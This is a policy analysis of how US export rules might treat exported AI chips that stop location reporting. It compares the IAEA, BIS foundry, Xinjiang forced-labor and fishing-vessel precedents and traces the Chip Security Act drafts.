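On 12 June 2025, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its obligations, mainly because it had failed for years to explain traces of nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The agency estimated that when the attacks began, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. In January 2026, inspectors still could not verify what had happened to it.

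Bombs contributed to that silence by damaging the sites and making them dangerous to enter, and Iran contributed by withholding access and information. The agency therefore reported that it could not account for the uranium, which is a narrower claim than that Iran had diverted it. A fire or a war at a data center could leave BIS in the same position, where diversion is a real possibility but the owner could not have kept the chips reporting.

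A reporting gap is easier to recover from with a chip than with a stock of uranium. If the chip sends a valid signed reply after six months, BIS knows that this particular chip still exists and perhaps roughly where it is, but not where it spent those months or who used it.

### The chip-foundry presumption

The closest US precedent for presuming something about an AI chip applies at the foundry, before the chip has an owner who can lose it. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, and the largest is TSMC in Taiwan. To know whether a chip needs an export license, the foundry must know how powerful the finished product will be, and the customer may have a reason to misstate this.

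The Chinese design company Sophgo apparently ordered about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC as if for its own products and diverted them to Huawei, which the United States had barred from obtaining such chips, according to an August 2026 letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026). Researchers at TechInsights found the TSMC-made part inside Huawei's AI processors in October 2024. TSMC faces a possible $1 billion penalty.

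The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously relied on warning signs. If a design had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, the foundry had to investigate. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this failed. Some restricted chips have fewer than 50 billion transistors. Contracts may forbid the foundry from studying a customer's design file, and a customer can have another company combine several modest pieces of silicon into one powerful package.

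Since January 2025, BIS has therefore presumed that a logic chip is a restricted data center chip if a foundry makes it with a "16/14 nanometer" or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors. The presumption applies when a foundry or packaging company wants to export the chip, and it means that the company needs a license for any destination. The company can overcome it in three ways:

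1. The designer is "approved," meaning that the US government has vetted it, or "authorized," a temporary status for designers based in Taiwan and certain allied countries whose details the foundry reports to BIS.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed destinations, and attests that the finished product is below a transistor limit.
3. A packaging company on BIS's approved list does the packaging and gives the same attestation.

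The limit is 30 billion transistors. For products without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. A company estimates the count for each piece of silicon by multiplying its area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter. At 100 million per square millimeter, a 250-square-millimeter piece has about 25 billion transistors and passes. Two such pieces in one package have 50 billion and fail, so it matters who does the packaging.

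None of the three routes relies on the customer's word alone. BIS decided that a customer's attestation was not enough because shell companies could lie. It accepted statements from companies that had handled the finished product or passed a government review.

The rule also avoids arguments about degrees of proof, because it asks whether a packaging company is on the list and whether its count is above the limit. If nobody qualified can confirm the count, the presumption stands and the exporter applies for a license, without being found guilty of anything. This is much milder than presuming that a company has already diverted a chip, because the exporter still has the goods and BIS can decide the case before they leave.

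BIS put most of the reporting on foundries because only a few companies can make such chips, while many more design and package them. For each authorized designer, the foundry sends BIS a quarterly report and fills in a questionnaire. The questions include whether a freight company is listed as the final destination and whether someone seems to be overpaying. If a "yes" remains unresolved, the foundry must investigate further before proceeding.

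For over a year, it was unclear whether everyone had to obey the presumption. Its worldwide license requirement had first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* concluded that the foundry rule remained in effect. The chairman of the House committee agreed and believed that TSMC and other foundries were following it, but he worried that some might read BIS's announcement differently and asked BIS to clarify.

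The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the foundry presumption and makes it harder to overcome. The change took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the remaining ways to overcome the presumption now depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

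*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, reports that neither attestation works any longer if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Only the route through an approved or authorized designer remains. The purpose is to stop Chinese companies from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and splitting designs into pieces small enough to pass.

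Suppose an honest designer in Singapore has a chip with 5 billion transistors that Samsung both makes and packages. Samsung can count the transistors as accurately as before, but the count no longer overcomes the presumption, so the designer must win approval or the exporter must get a license. BIS is in effect treating a company's region as evidence against it, which is unfair to individual companies in the way that critics of statistical evidence describe. According to 이, small designers without approved status were the main users of the attestations. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, so the burden also falls on businesses in countries that BIS trusts.

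The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has found its vetting slow. Authorized status was supposed to become harder to get after 13 April 2026, but *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (BIS, 2026) moved the date to 31 December, partly to give the agency time to process applications. From then on, a designer keeps the status for only 180 days after applying for approval. BIS expected the extension to produce 75 more requests for an opinion and 20 more approved designers. A presumption that honest companies can rebut only through government review will delay them whenever the government falls behind.

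It is harder to judge how well the presumption works, because BIS has not published how many exports the presumption stopped or how many of those chips turned out to be harmless. The House committee's chairman asked BIS for a briefing on whether it had found any diversion by companies that ignored the rule.

### Goods from Xinjiang

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act makes companies prove much more. It builds on a 1930 ban on imports made with forced labor. Since 21 June 2022, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has had to presume that goods made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region, or by companies on a government list, fall under the ban. An importer normally has thirty days to respond after CBP detains a shipment, and can ask for more time.

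The importer can rebut the presumption only if it has followed the government's guidance on checking its supply chain, answered all of CBP's questions completely, and shown by clear and convincing evidence that no forced labor went into the goods. CBP must report any exception to Congress and publish the decision. It granted no exceptions in the first two years.

Importers nearly always try to show that the law doesn't apply to their goods. A shirtmaker might use purchase orders and shipping records to trace its cotton to a farm in Texas. If CBP accepts that nothing came from Xinjiang or a listed company, it releases the shipment, and the importer doesn't have to meet the standard of clear and convincing evidence. By August 2025, CBP had stopped more than 16,000 shipments worth about $3.7 billion, and it later let thousands of them in. Much of the value was in electronics from Malaysia, Vietnam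 and Thailand, because the presumption still applies to a component after a factory in another country builds it into a product.

A rule for chips that stop reporting could have the same two routes. An owner could end the matter by showing an inspector the chip in its licensed rack, which would be like tracing the cotton to Texas. Proving that a missing chip was not diverted would be like proving that a factory in Xinjiang used no forced labor. If the rule required clear and convincing evidence of that, most honest owners of missing chips would probably lose, as the provider with a 60 percent chance of innocence did in the first section's comparison.

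Importers complain that they must prove a negative through several layers of suppliers, some of which won't say where they buy materials. Several auditing companies stopped inspecting factories in Xinjiang because they could not do it credibly, which removed the most obvious source of proof. Small importers have less power to demand records from a supplier. A large manufacturer may also send its traceable goods to the United States and sell the rest elsewhere, so the law cleans up American imports without changing conditions in Xinjiang.

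Defenders answer that these difficulties are the reason for the presumption. Workers in Xinjiang cannot speak freely to an investigator, and the Chinese government controls access to the factories. If CBP had to prove forced labor shipment by shipment, people who hid it well could evade the law. The importer chooses its suppliers and can stop buying from one that won't produce records.

This defense is strongest where abuse is widespread and outsiders can't investigate, and neither condition clearly holds for AI chips. Under the median smuggling estimate, about 3.3 percent of the computing power in the broadest comparison had been diverted. Officials can visit a data center in Malaysia if the Malaysian government agrees. The argument fits a reseller that repeatedly loses chips and refuses to identify its buyers better than it fits every company with a chip that has stopped reporting.

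CBP also holds the shipment while the importer looks for documents. A wrong decision costs the importer a sale and storage fees, but the goods are still there. When a chip stops reporting, BIS does not have the chip and can only hold the owner's next order.

### When a fishing boat's transmitter fails

Fisheries rules deal most directly with equipment that stops reporting. Many fishing boats must carry a vessel monitoring system, which sends their position to the authorities by satellite and is separate from the collision-avoidance signals that Welch and colleagues studied. Salt water, power faults and bad antennas make some failures inevitable, so the rules specify what captains must do when the system fails.

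In the western and central Pacific, a boat whose automatic reports stop may keep fishing for a time if its captain reports its position manually several times a day. If the automatic reports have not resumed after about thirty days, the country whose flag the boat flies must order it to stop fishing, stow its gear and return to port, though the boat can get a short extension in exceptional cases. The European Union's 2011 fisheries rules required a manual report every four hours and barred a boat from leaving port with a broken device unless its authorities allowed it. If a boat's device failed repeatedly, the authorities had to have it checked, including for tampering.

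Under these rules, the captain must report by other means and the owner must repair the device. Failing to do either is an offense in itself, so nobody has to decide whether the boat fished illegally. An honest owner can nearly always comply, but might be unable to meet a duty to prove where the boat was while the device wasn't reporting.

Manual reports are weak evidence because a captain can invent a position. They are useful mainly because they record a claim that officials could later check against sightings from a patrol plane or another boat's records. The trip to port provides a better check because officials can inspect the catch and the transmitter together.

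A chip operator could likewise send BIS a dated report with the serial number, the fault and the expected repair date, while the rest of the data center kept running. If the chip was still not reporting after thirty days, the operator would have to show it to an inspector or ship it to an embassy, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest. The analogy is weaker for a stolen chip, because its former owner can't present it for inspection.

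### The rules compared

The first table shows how each rule works. The second separates three situations that a chip rule could easily confuse: a company cannot explain a gap, refuses an inspection, or has broken the law.

| Rule | Trigger | Time allowed | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified List | Officials cannot complete an end-use check | 60 days if the host government is the obstacle, then 60 more before the Entity List | The party must pass a check; no stated standard of proof |
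| Foundry presumption | A foundry or packager wants to export an advanced logic chip | None; the exporter needs a route or a license before shipping | The exporter needs a trusted designer or, for some countries, a trusted transistor count |
| Forced-labor presumption | Goods have a link to Xinjiang or a listed company | Normally thirty days after detention | The importer must prove the absence of forced labor by clear and convincing evidence, or show that the goods have no such link |
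| Nuclear safeguards, paragraph 19 | The board finds that the agency cannot verify the absence of diversion | Every reasonable opportunity to reassure the board | The country must supply reassurance; the board judges it without a fixed standard |
| Vessel monitoring, western and central Pacific | Automatic position reports stop | About thirty days of manual reports | The captain must report and the owner must repair the device |

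| Rule | Failure to explain | Failure to admit inspectors | Proven violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS end-use checks | Unverified List | Entity List, at once if the company obstructs the check and after both 60-day periods if its government does | Fines, prosecution or the Entity List |
| Foundry presumption | License requirement | Possible loss of approved status | Fines or prosecution |
| Forced-labor presumption | CBP keeps the goods out | The importer loses evidence it may need | CBP can seize the goods and impose penalties |
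| Nuclear safeguards | More questions, then a possible report to the Security Council | The same, as with North Korea in 1993 | The same report, with sanctions if the council agrees |
| Vessel monitoring | Manual reports, then an order to return to port | A separate offense | Fines or loss of the fishing license |

The Malaysian provider would fare very differently under each of these rules. Fisheries authorities would have accepted its first report and told it to restore contact within the month. Under its present rules, BIS could add the provider to the Unverified List once officials had visited and failed to find the board, and would remove it after a successful check. Under the foundry rule's approach to evidence, the courier's receipt would count for little, but the server maker's confirmation would settle the matter. Under the forced-labor standard, the provider would lose unless it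 could find the board or come close to proving what had happened to it.

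## The proposed US chip rules and the defaults they would set

No US rule yet imposes a legal consequence solely because an AI chip stops reporting. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may pass as part of this year's defense bill, could change that. An early version of the bill included a duty to report signs of diversion. A later version replaced it with a duty to report when nobody can rule out diversion. Neither version would have BIS presume that a chip was diverted because it stopped reporting.

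### From "credible information" to "fail to confirm"

Rep. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, lists Illinois Democrat Bill Foster as co-lead and Sen. Tom Cotton as the sponsor of a Senate companion. The original version would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. License holders would have had to report promptly to BIS if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was somewhere other than the place named in the license application, that someone had diverted it to another user, or that someone had tampered or tried to tamper with it.

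That list doesn't include a chip that simply stops reporting. An exporter that discovered someone had deliberately removed the reporting software might have had credible information of tampering, but one that noticed only missing heartbeats would have had no duty to report them. The duty also depended on what the exporter learned, so a company that never investigated its silent chips would have had less to report to BIS than one that did.

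A July 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee's website kept the same trigger. Another draft, dated 29 August 2025, gave Commerce a year instead of 180 days.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a different trigger in March 2026, by a vote of 42 to 0 according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the clause, which would require Commerce to issue a final rule within a year. The rule would have to include a duty to inform BIS whenever chip security mechanisms "fail to confirm" that a chip "has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern." Companies would first get a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. The wording resembles the nuclear formula in the last section, which also applies when no one can verify that nothing was diverted.

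A draft of 17 June 2026 kept the duty. Eleven days later, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), written for the House defense bill, replaced "includes" with "may include."

| Version | What someone would report to BIS | Must Commerce require the report? | Deadline for Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | Credible information of a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Yes | 180 days |
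| Committee text, March 2026 | A failure to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern | Yes | One year |
| Amendment of 28 June 2026 | The same | No, Commerce may choose | One year |

Under the amendment, Commerce would still have to require some way of checking on exported chips, but it could leave out the requirement to report failed checks to BIS. A chip designer might then know that 500 chips had stopped replying and keep that in its own records until BIS asked. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence appears to work that way today.

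### What the reporting clause would cover

The "fail to confirm" clause can require a report even when a chip replies, and it doesn't require evidence of diversion. In the first section's example, the chip is licensed for a data center near Kuala Lumpur, and the trusted server is in Singapore. If the chip doesn't reply, the mechanism has failed to confirm anything, and a report is due once the repair time runs out. A 40-millisecond reply shows that the chip is working but doesn't rule out that it is in Shenzhen, so read literally, the clause requires a report in that case too.

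If the reply takes half a millisecond, the chip must be within 50 kilometers of the Singapore server if the signal went by fiber, and within 75 at the speed of light in a vacuum, so it has left its licensed site. Huizenga's amendment defines a destination of concern as a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia, or any other country that Commerce adds. Unless Commerce added Singapore, the mechanism would have confirmed that the chip is not in a destination of concern, and nobody would have to report it under this clause. The 2025 bill would have required a report because the chip's location differed from the one in the application. It would also have covered a chip that passed to an unauthorized user without leaving the country.

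The new trigger is therefore better at catching chips that disappear, but it is more likely to miss chips that stop in a permitted country on the way to a prohibited one. The alleged smuggling routes ran through Southeast Asia and Taiwan, so a move between two permitted countries may be the last warning BIS gets. Commerce could require reports of both disappearances and such moves, since the amendment doesn't change its other export-control powers.

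Commerce would decide how long companies get for repairs. In the earlier example of 10,000 exported chips, 980 lawful chips and 170 diverted ones stop reporting for at least a day, so a one-day limit would produce 1,150 reports a year. With a thirty-day limit, BIS would receive 258 reports, 160 of them about diverted chips. The longer limit spares BIS nearly 900 reports about lawful chips and loses only ten about diverted ones, but it gives a smuggler a month's head start, and the servers in the Supermicro case allegedly reached China within weeks.

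It is unclear how tampering fits into this schedule. The 2025 bill required tampering to be reported promptly. The later text mentions evidence of tampering in the sentence that allows time for repair, so a company might argue that it has the same thirty days to investigate a chip whose software has plainly been sabotaged. A final rule could rule out that reading by setting a shorter deadline for tampering.

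The 2025 bill placed the duty to report on the license holder. The later clause doesn't assign the duty to anyone, and the amendment directs Commerce to ask the public which "categories of persons" should have it. The exporter might know less about a silent chip than NVIDIA or the operator does. If a chip never checked in, its operator could be a shell company that does not intend to report anything. Commerce would also have to decide whether a power cut that silences 5,000 chips requires one report or 5,000.

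### What happens after a report

Once BIS receives a report, the text doesn't require it to find against the company, visit, refuse a license or impose a fine. It also sets no burden or standard of proof. A company whose chip burned out would have broken no rule if it reported this on time, but failing to report it could violate the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main export-control statute, because the amendment treats a violation of the new regulations as a violation of that act. Similarly, when a fishing vessel's transmitter fails, the captain commits an offense only by failing to report by other means.

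Huizenga's amendment would let Commerce check the ownership and location of any exported chip however it thinks appropriate, and keep a record of each chip's location and current user. To maintain that record, it could demand information from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution or export. BIS could therefore follow up by questioning the warehouse that supposedly stored a server or the freight company that moved it. The 2025 bill allowed BIS to demand such information only from license holders.

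This power could support a duty to explain even though Congress never mentions one. BIS could ask the operator of a chip that isn't reporting where the chip is and who is using it, and the operator would have to answer. But the record is optional, which Rehman considers a mistake. The record would be particularly useful for chips that never check in, because BIS can't notice that one is missing without a list of the chips that should exist.

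The amendment also carries over the 2018 act's procedural rules. These rules exempt most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. Civil fines are an exception and require notice and a chance at a hearing. A company that lost a license over a chip that stopped reporting would have fewer ways to contest the decision than one that BIS tried to fine, although losing the license could cost it far more than a fine.

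### Ways to comply without a ping

Many exported chips might never have to check in at all. The amendment accepts four kinds of chip security mechanism:

1. Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site.
2. Periodic company attestations that all the chips are accounted for.
3. Ping-based location verification through a trusted server.
4. Any other method that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not been illegally diverted.

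Commerce would choose among them. For a site that relies on audits, a "failure to confirm" would be a canceled visit or a count that comes up short. A short count is better evidence of diversion than the same number of missed heartbeats, because an auditor can still count a burned-out board that has stopped reporting. Counts are less reliable if someone has filled the racks with replicas, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case.

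A company attestation relies on the company's word, but the company must be headquartered in the United States, be a subsidiary of one that is, or be an entity that Commerce considers reliable. If it is an American company or a subsidiary of one, Commerce must also determine that it verifiably certifies continuous and secure control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. An American cloud provider running its own building in Malaysia could probably certify this. It also has staff and property within reach of American courts, so a false statement would be riskier for it than for a shell company.

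The certification covers only repairs that the company performs or directly supervises. A board returned to the server maker seems to fall outside it, yet hardware failures that need vendor repair are the most likely to last for weeks. A well-drafted final rule would require the vendor's confirmation, with serial numbers, for any chip that leaves the building. The text also leaves unclear what a non-American company would have to certify once Commerce had judged it reliable.

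Commerce could vary the mechanism "by geographical region and by party," according to the risk of diversion. It might require pings from a new reseller in Malaysia and accept a yearly audit from an established bank in Norway. Varying it by party would let Commerce consider a company's own record, which avoids some of the unfairness of judging it by its region. The clause covers only mechanisms, so it leaves open whether the repair time or the burden of proof could also differ between countries. The proposed regulations would also have to explain how the rules work in countries whose privacy or data-localization laws limit what data can be sent abroad.

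Older chips may need one of the alternatives. Commerce could require only techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law, and the amendment does not direct it to require physical hardware changes for location verification. The H200 cannot attest through Fleet Intelligence, so if an H200 and a Blackwell chip both stopped reporting, they might be subject to different mechanisms.

The requirement would cover only products designed or marketed for data centers, and it would apply only when someone exports a chip, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips already abroad would apparently not be covered until they moved again. The amendment also would not direct Commerce to regulate chips inside the United States, so it would do little about a front company like the one in the Tampa case.

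### The kill-switch clause and the waiver

Under one of the amendment's rules of construction, the text cannot be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." A kill switch disables a chip remotely, and geofencing disables it outside a permitted area. The clause does not prohibit Commerce from requiring these mechanisms, and another rule of construction preserves whatever enforcement powers it already has.

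The first bill, Huizenga's 2025 text, required Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips and to adopt any additional mechanisms it found appropriate. The 2026 amendment drops the quoted phrase from the list of methods to study and makes adopting additional mechanisms optional.

The waiver addresses the possibility that buyers switch to other suppliers, and a great many would have to switch to trigger it. It would not help a provider with one unexplained chip. Commerce could suspend any of the requirements if it found, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments, that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. It would also have to find that its existing powers had not dealt with the volume of foreign chips outside the rules, and send Congress a quantitative analysis at least 30 days before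 the suspension.

### Where the bill stands

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, and legislators often attach other measures to it. The House passed its version in July 2026 while the Senate's was stalled, as Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) reported. That month, *Tech* (2026), a news item on the website of Sen. Jim Banks' office, reported that senators planned to include the Chip Security Act in a package of changes to their bill. The package would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which restricts chipmaking equipment.

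On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A day later, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills, and Bloomberg expected them to release the full package within days.

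As of that report, they had not released the wording. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring. That description fits the March text and the June amendment equally well, so it's unclear from it whether the final rule must include a reporting duty or only may. If the President signed the bill on 31 December 2026 with the amendment's timetable, Commerce would have to send Congress a report on possible mechanisms by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September, and issue a final rule by the end of the year. Until then, a chip that stopped reporting would have no special status under the act, whichever wording became law.

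### Supporters and opponents

The sponsors mainly argue that smuggling is serious and current enforcement is inadequate. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that exporters need confidence that chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) urged members to vote for the bill as a bipartisan security measure. Sen. Elizabeth Warren, quoted by Faisal, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to." This goes further than the known texts, which would let a company rely on an audit or a signed statement instead of tagging its chips.

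The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* bases its case on the smuggling prosecutions, including allegations that smugglers staged dummy servers and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. These allegations are a good reason to check a chip's signing key as well as the sticker on its server. They give much weaker support for presuming that a chip that stops reporting has been diverted, because a smuggler who can fool an auditor doesn't need to explain a missing chip.

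The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, opposed the bill three weeks before the committee vote. SIA (2026) objected to blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that they could undermine global trust in American chips. The June amendment meets part of this objection by allowing audits and not requiring hardware changes. The worry about trust remains, because a foreign hospital may dislike a chip that reports on it even if the reporting works well.

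The objection that chip tracking is infeasible has become weaker. According to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 MIT Technology Review report, NVIDIA privately told Foster that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable. NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence from foreign neoclouds also suggests that tracking is feasible. Neither shows how many lawful chips will fail to report, or what NVIDIA thinks BIS should conclude when one does.

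The cybersecurity objection is that any channel for querying a chip could also let attackers in. A mandatory kill switch would be more dangerous, because anyone who took control of it could shut down a data center. A record of every advanced chip's location would also attract foreign spies. Huizenga's 2025 bill directed Commerce to study whether each additional mechanism might create new vulnerabilities, and his 2026 amendment says that it does not require any mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. Owners who block outside connections because of these risks will cause failed confirmations, which the act requires someone to report.

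Some critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a company could prepare for them. The alleged replicas in the Supermicro case make this a serious complaint. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too long and blames industry pressure, but offers no evidence of it.

In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) argued for leaving chip measures out of the defense bill entirely to avoid harming the AI chip industry. The Chinese embassy warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains, as quoted in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

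### What CSET's researchers recommend

Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at CSET made the most detailed comparison of the available methods. In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise says they judged each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification met all four criteria. Mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory tools and the other ways of locating a chip all failed on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

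The researchers recommend that BIS at first accept any method that passes all four tests. The June amendment is less strict. It lists inventories and company attestations as acceptable mechanisms, while CSET's criteria would exclude at least the inventories that rely on software tools instead of a visit. The result also counts against Avellar and Grunewald's suggestion that owners mail silent chips to an embassy, unless staff can test a board's signing key when it arrives.

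To compare costs, the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did, so the result doesn't depend on a particular assumption about prices or smuggling rates. But the scenarios are all variations on a model, so simulating more of them provides no new evidence about real smugglers.

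Feldgoise still wants inspections as a supplement, especially for follow-up enforcement. In the earlier example, where 200 of 10,000 exported chips are diverted, an inspector who picks chips at random must check on about 50 to discover one diversion. An inspector who checks only the 258 chips that have been silent for thirty days discovers 160 diversions, or one for every 1.6 chips, even though silence alone doesn't prove diversion. Some random visits remain worthwhile because this inspector would miss the 40 diverted chips that are not on the silent list.

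In the interview, Feldgoise describes location verification as a source of leads and a way to make smuggling more expensive, but does not argue for punishing a company because its chip stopped replying.

### Four possible defaults

Whichever wording Congress adopts, Commerce will have to decide what happens after a failed check. The table lists four options, from mildest to harshest.

| Default | Who must show what | Standard of proof | Consequence |
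|---|---|---|---|
| No inference without other evidence | BIS must prove diversion without relying on the silence | The usual one for the sanction | None from silence alone |
| Duty to explain after a grace period | The company must produce some evidence of a lawful cause; BIS must then prove diversion | More likely than not, for BIS | An end-use check; with no answer, BIS may treat diversion as established |
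| Rebuttable presumption affecting future licenses | The company must persuade BIS that nobody diverted the chip | More likely than not, for the company | BIS holds or refuses new licenses |
| Automatic liability or shutdown | BIS need only show that the chip missed its deadline | None concerning diversion | A fine, or a chip that stops working |

The 2025 bill comes closest to the first default, because it called for exporters to report information about diversion but did not address chips that stop reporting. In the hypothetical Malaysian case, there would be evidence besides the chip's silence, since the server maker has no record of the board that the provider says it sent for repair. But BIS would probably never learn this, because nothing would prompt it to ask the provider about the chip or to call the server maker.

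The March 2026 text requires someone to tell BIS that the check failed, but a bare notice with a serial number could satisfy the clause. To create a duty to explain, Commerce would have to require the report to give a cause and attach a record of it. The Malaysian provider's courier receipt would then meet that duty, and BIS would have to prove diversion, using the server maker's answer as part of its case.

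Under the third default, the same provider would lose if its account and BIS's were equally likely. BIS would hold the provider's next license until the provider found the board or obtained better proof, but the provider would not pay a fine. No version of the bill includes such a presumption, the sponsors have not proposed one, and CSET's interview contains no such proposal. BIS already applies a milder version when it puts a company on the Unverified List after a failed check. A license hold would be a severe sanction for a cloud provider that buys chips every quarter but, like the Unverified List, would not be severe for a shell company.

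The fourth default combines two very different fines. A fine for missing the deadline could penalize only poor reporting. The March text already allows a narrow version of this, because a company that failed to file a required report would violate export law. A fine for diversion based on the same evidence would be much harsher, because the Malaysian provider would owe it on 31 March even if the board turned up in April.

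Shutdown has some support outside Congress. The IAPS paper on location verification mentions disabling chips whose location nobody can verify, and *5G CATS* would build enforcement into the hardware. A command sent over the internet can't reach a smuggled chip that never goes online, so an automatic shutdown would have to work without a connection, for example by making the chip stop unless it regularly received a signed renewal. That requirement would also stop lawful chips behind a failed network link, so a fault that now causes a missed report would leave the owner unable to use the machine.
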